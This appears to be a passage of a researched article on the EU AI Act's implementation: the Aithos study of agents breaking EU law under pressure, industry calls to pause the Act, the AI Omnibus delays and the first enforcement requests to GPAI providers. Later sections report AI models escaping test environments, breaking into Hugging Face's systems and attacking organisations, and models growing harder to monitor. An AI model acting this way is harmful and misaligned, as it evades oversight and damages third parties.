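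Aithos disclosed other limits. It had not told the agents to obey the law, and the system playing the user could read their internal reasoning to find better ways to pressure them. The results can therefore be used to compare how well models resist unlawful use, but not to predict how often agents break the law in ordinary work. The three judges were versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, model families that were also being tested, although their verdicts matched the human reviewers' in 96.7% of cases.

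Some of the coverage went further than the study. Chandler (2026), in *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows*, wrote that leading models "broke EU law consistently". Euronews, in *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds* (2026), described agents that "actively resist EU regulation to get what they want". In the simulations, however, the agents pursued goals set by a company or user. Aithos wrote that when an agent breaks EU law, the organisation that provides or deploys the agent is liable, not the company that supplies the underlying model.

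## The calls to pause or simplify the Act

Four months after his article on the compliance test, Coulter was at Sifted and the Commission was considering changes to the Act. On 24 February 2025, he reported that the law could soon be "tweaked" during a "fitness check" of the EU's technology rules, expected before the end of the year. He relied on MLex's report that Lucilla Sioli had described the review as a reflection that was under way and added that "we will see what it brings about".

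That committed the Commission to very little, and according to MLex's headline, no major changes were expected. A Commission spokesperson declined to comment to Coulter, who put the remark in the context of a wider complaint that strict rules were holding European AI companies back against richer American ones. Some technology leaders were even calling for a "DOGE for Europe", after the deregulating US agency that Elon Musk then oversaw.

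### The startups' letter

By June some politicians and founders wanted the EU to pause the Act altogether. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, broke with other EU leaders and demanded a freeze on planned enforcement of the rules, citing risks to technological progress. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Stockholm health-technology company Kry, told Sifted that Kristersson had inspired him to draft an open letter. Within days he had the support of nearly 30 industry leaders. Coulter and Maya Dharampal-Hornby published the exclusive on 30 June, about a month before the GPAI duties were due to begin.

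The signatories included Anton Osika, a co-founder of the app-building company Lovable; Harry Stebbings, an investor and podcaster; and executives from the AI video company Synthesia, the legal software company Legora and the scooter company Voi. They asked for "a workable implementation plan" instead of what they called a "rushed ticking time bomb". The code of practice was still unfinished, and they did not think companies could prepare for the rules without knowing what they would mean in practice.

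Some of the people Sifted interviewed objected to more than the timing. Julia Elf, who had co-founded a new company with Schildt, said large firms could afford lawyers and compliance staff but startups might not have the resources. She expected less innovation and more concentration as a result, and thought startups might move elsewhere or investors might avoid European companies. Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, warned that without a common baseline each member state would interpret and enforce the rules differently, which would split the single market.

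Everyone quoted in the article criticised the Act or wanted a pause. Sifted asked the Commission for comment, but the article includes no reply and no other defence of the timetable.

In a follow-up the next day, Sifted found more founders who wanted the EU to reconsider, for somewhat conflicting reasons. Oscar Höglund of the music company Epidemic Sound feared the code was watering down copyright obligations and wanted more time to make the rules stricter, which was probably not the aim of most of Schildt's signatories. John Diklev, who founded the energy provider Flower, thought the Act did too little for clean energy. Karl Rosander, the founder of a drone maker, feared that Europe would come to depend on foreign AI in sectors such as defence, although the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

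### Large companies and governments

On 3 July the heads of much larger European companies published their own letter. They asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" for both the GPAI duties and the high-risk rules, and to use the time to simplify them. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that 50 business leaders backed the request, including some from trade associations, Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips.

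Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, signed too. His company develops GPAI models, so the August deadline applied to it directly. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) reports that Mensch had said publicly only three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem.

Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025) reported on the day of the letter that Google, Meta and several unnamed EU governments also wanted a delay. Sweden's position was already public. Poland had drafted proposals for the Council that included "stop the clock" legislation, which the EU had already used to postpone its corporate sustainability rules. According to Pinsent Masons, the Polish proposals could have covered the AI Act's enforcement provisions.

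A Commission spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission remained committed to the goals of the Act. He also caused some confusion by saying that the code might only apply from the end of 2025, although the duties it covered would still become binding on 2 August. The Commission was more flexible on the high-risk rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had told Politico that a decision on delaying them would depend partly on whether the technical standards were finished.

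### Were the rules ready?

Laura Caroli, an AI policy researcher, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published their reply on 10 July. Uuk was defending GPAI provisions in the Act that he had helped to shape, and his institute had taken part in drafting the code.

The startups had written that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Caroli and Uuk answered that the rules did exist, in Articles 53 and 55. The code was a voluntary aid, and companies had known the August date for about a year. Only the handful of companies providing models with systemic risk would face the strictest duties, and many of those had already published similar safety frameworks. Fines were another year away. They added that a delay would penalise companies that had prepared in good faith.

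They were right about the law, since the duties did not depend on the code. But they based their statement that the code was ready on an overview that participants had seen a week earlier, and the Commission released the actual text only hours after their article appeared. The template for the training-content summaries followed two weeks later. At the end of June, a model developer could fairly complain that it didn't know how much detail the Commission wanted, although a year without fines made that uncertainty much less harmful.

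Most of the startups named in Sifted's article were not in this position. Voi rents out scooters, and Lovable and Legora built their products on other companies' language models. Very little would have changed for startups like these on 2 August 2025, because the new duties fell on their suppliers. They even stood to gain from the duty to give information to downstream developers. Nick Moës, who runs the advocacy group The Future Society, told Reuters that the code would make it harder for US companies to mislead business customers into adopting unreliable products. Pausing the GPAI rules would have delayed these benefits.

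Fine-tuning can make a startup a provider too, but under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as a rule of thumb, the further training must use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Few startups could afford that with a leading model.

The duties that do reach a startup depend on what it sells:

- Since February 2025 it has had to avoid the banned uses and attend to its staff's "AI literacy", meaning that they understand the technology well enough to use it.
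- Since August 2026, if it offers a chatbot, it must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. If its product generates text, images, audio or video, the output needs a machine-readable mark. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, lists these among the transparency duties of Article 50.
- If its product screens job applicants or scores people's credit, the high-risk rules will apply. These are much heavier, with requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

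The high-risk rules can also apply to companies that did not build the system. A business becomes the legal provider if it puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls this "a degree of legal fiction", because the new provider may have to answer for a system to which it has little or no access. Stephanie Leonard of the navigation company TomTom, whose founders signed Schildt's letter, had made a related complaint to Sifted that the rules were unclear for companies that use other people's models.

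The startups' case was therefore much stronger against the high-risk rules than against the GPAI duties that were about to start. Their argument about costs was also stronger against the high-risk rules, because even a five-person firm selling recruitment software has to meet them, while the strictest GPAI duties fall on companies that can train the largest models. In its proposal to amend the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission accepted that the compliance burden falls disproportionately on smaller companies.

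Voica's warning about diverging enforcement barely applies to GPAI models, which the Commission supervises centrally. But national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and many countries were late in appointing those authorities.

The prediction that startups would leave is harder to assess. The Act still covers a company that moves abroad if it sells in the EU, so to escape the Act it would also have to give up its European customers. Investors might still prefer startups whose main market is elsewhere, but Sifted's article gave no example of a company that had left or lost funding because of the Act.

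### What the AI Omnibus changed

The GPAI duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned. On 19 November, nine months after Sioli's cautious remark, the Commission proposed changes to the Act in the AI Omnibus, which gave the critics part of what they wanted.

The European Commission's reasons were that countries had been slow to designate their authorities and the bodies that check whether products conform, and that the technical standards for high-risk systems did not exist yet. Companies would have had to show that they met requirements without an agreed way of measuring them. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

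Negotiators from Parliament and the Council failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

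Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) sets out the old and new dates, of which these matter most here:

| Rule | Date in the 2024 text | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI duties for new models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement against GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or seeing a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
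| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The large companies had asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. They got 16 months for the listed high-risk uses, 12 months for regulated products and no delay for GPAI models. It is hard to know how much the letters contributed, because the Commission could see for itself that the standards were missing.

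The Omnibus also extended certain concessions for small and medium-sized businesses, such as simpler documentation, to slightly larger ones. It set up an EU-level "sandbox", a supervised environment for testing AI systems, with priority access for startups and other smaller firms. It also softened the duty on AI literacy, which Coulter had mentioned in February 2025. Companies no longer have to "ensure" a level of competence among their staff, and governments and the Commission are supposed to help them develop it.

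Parliament and the Council did not accept everything the Commission proposed. The Commission had wanted to drop the requirement that a company working in a high-risk area enter its system in a public EU database even if it concludes that the system is exempt. The requirement remains, but the procedure is now simpler.

Voica's concern about fragmentation still applies to many startups. According to Cooley, the AI Office now has exclusive power, with some exceptions, to supervise a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the underlying GPAI model. OpenAI's own products meet that condition, but a startup's product built on OpenAI's model doesn't, so the startup generally answers to national authorities.

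The standards are still not available, despite the extra time. In September 2026 Slaughter and May wrote that they were "still nowhere to be seen", and that even the draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk had arrived only weeks before the original deadline. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to when standards or other support became available, but the final law has fixed dates. If the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them unless legislators grant another delay.

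Some guidance is arriving earlier this time. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### The first enforcement steps

The Commission gained its powers over GPAI providers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office had said it preferred to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses its concerns with a company before using formal powers. It moved to formal requests about three weeks later.

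Safety had become a pressing question by then, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic had said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", though he did not find them especially simple. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one.

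Virkkunen explained the requests in an interview with Euractiv. The questions about copyright went to companies that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer safety questions about how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers received no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

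If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quoted him from the news agency AFP and considered this the first time that the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was not quite true because the main high-risk rules were still more than a year away.

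dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models had escaped. In November Uuk summarised further details from the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

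The Commission now faced public pressure from the other side as well. In an open letter, The Future Society and two other non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to enforce the GPAI rules in full. They were particularly concerned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims.

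Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson answered that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026 there was no report of a fine against any GPAI provider.

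A case against either company would face a legal difficulty because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view, since its duty to assess systemic risks extends to a model's development. The outcome may depend largely on whether the models involved were already on the EU market. The European Commission had acknowledged in its Omnibus proposal a year earlier that companies needed guidance on how the research exemptions work in practice.
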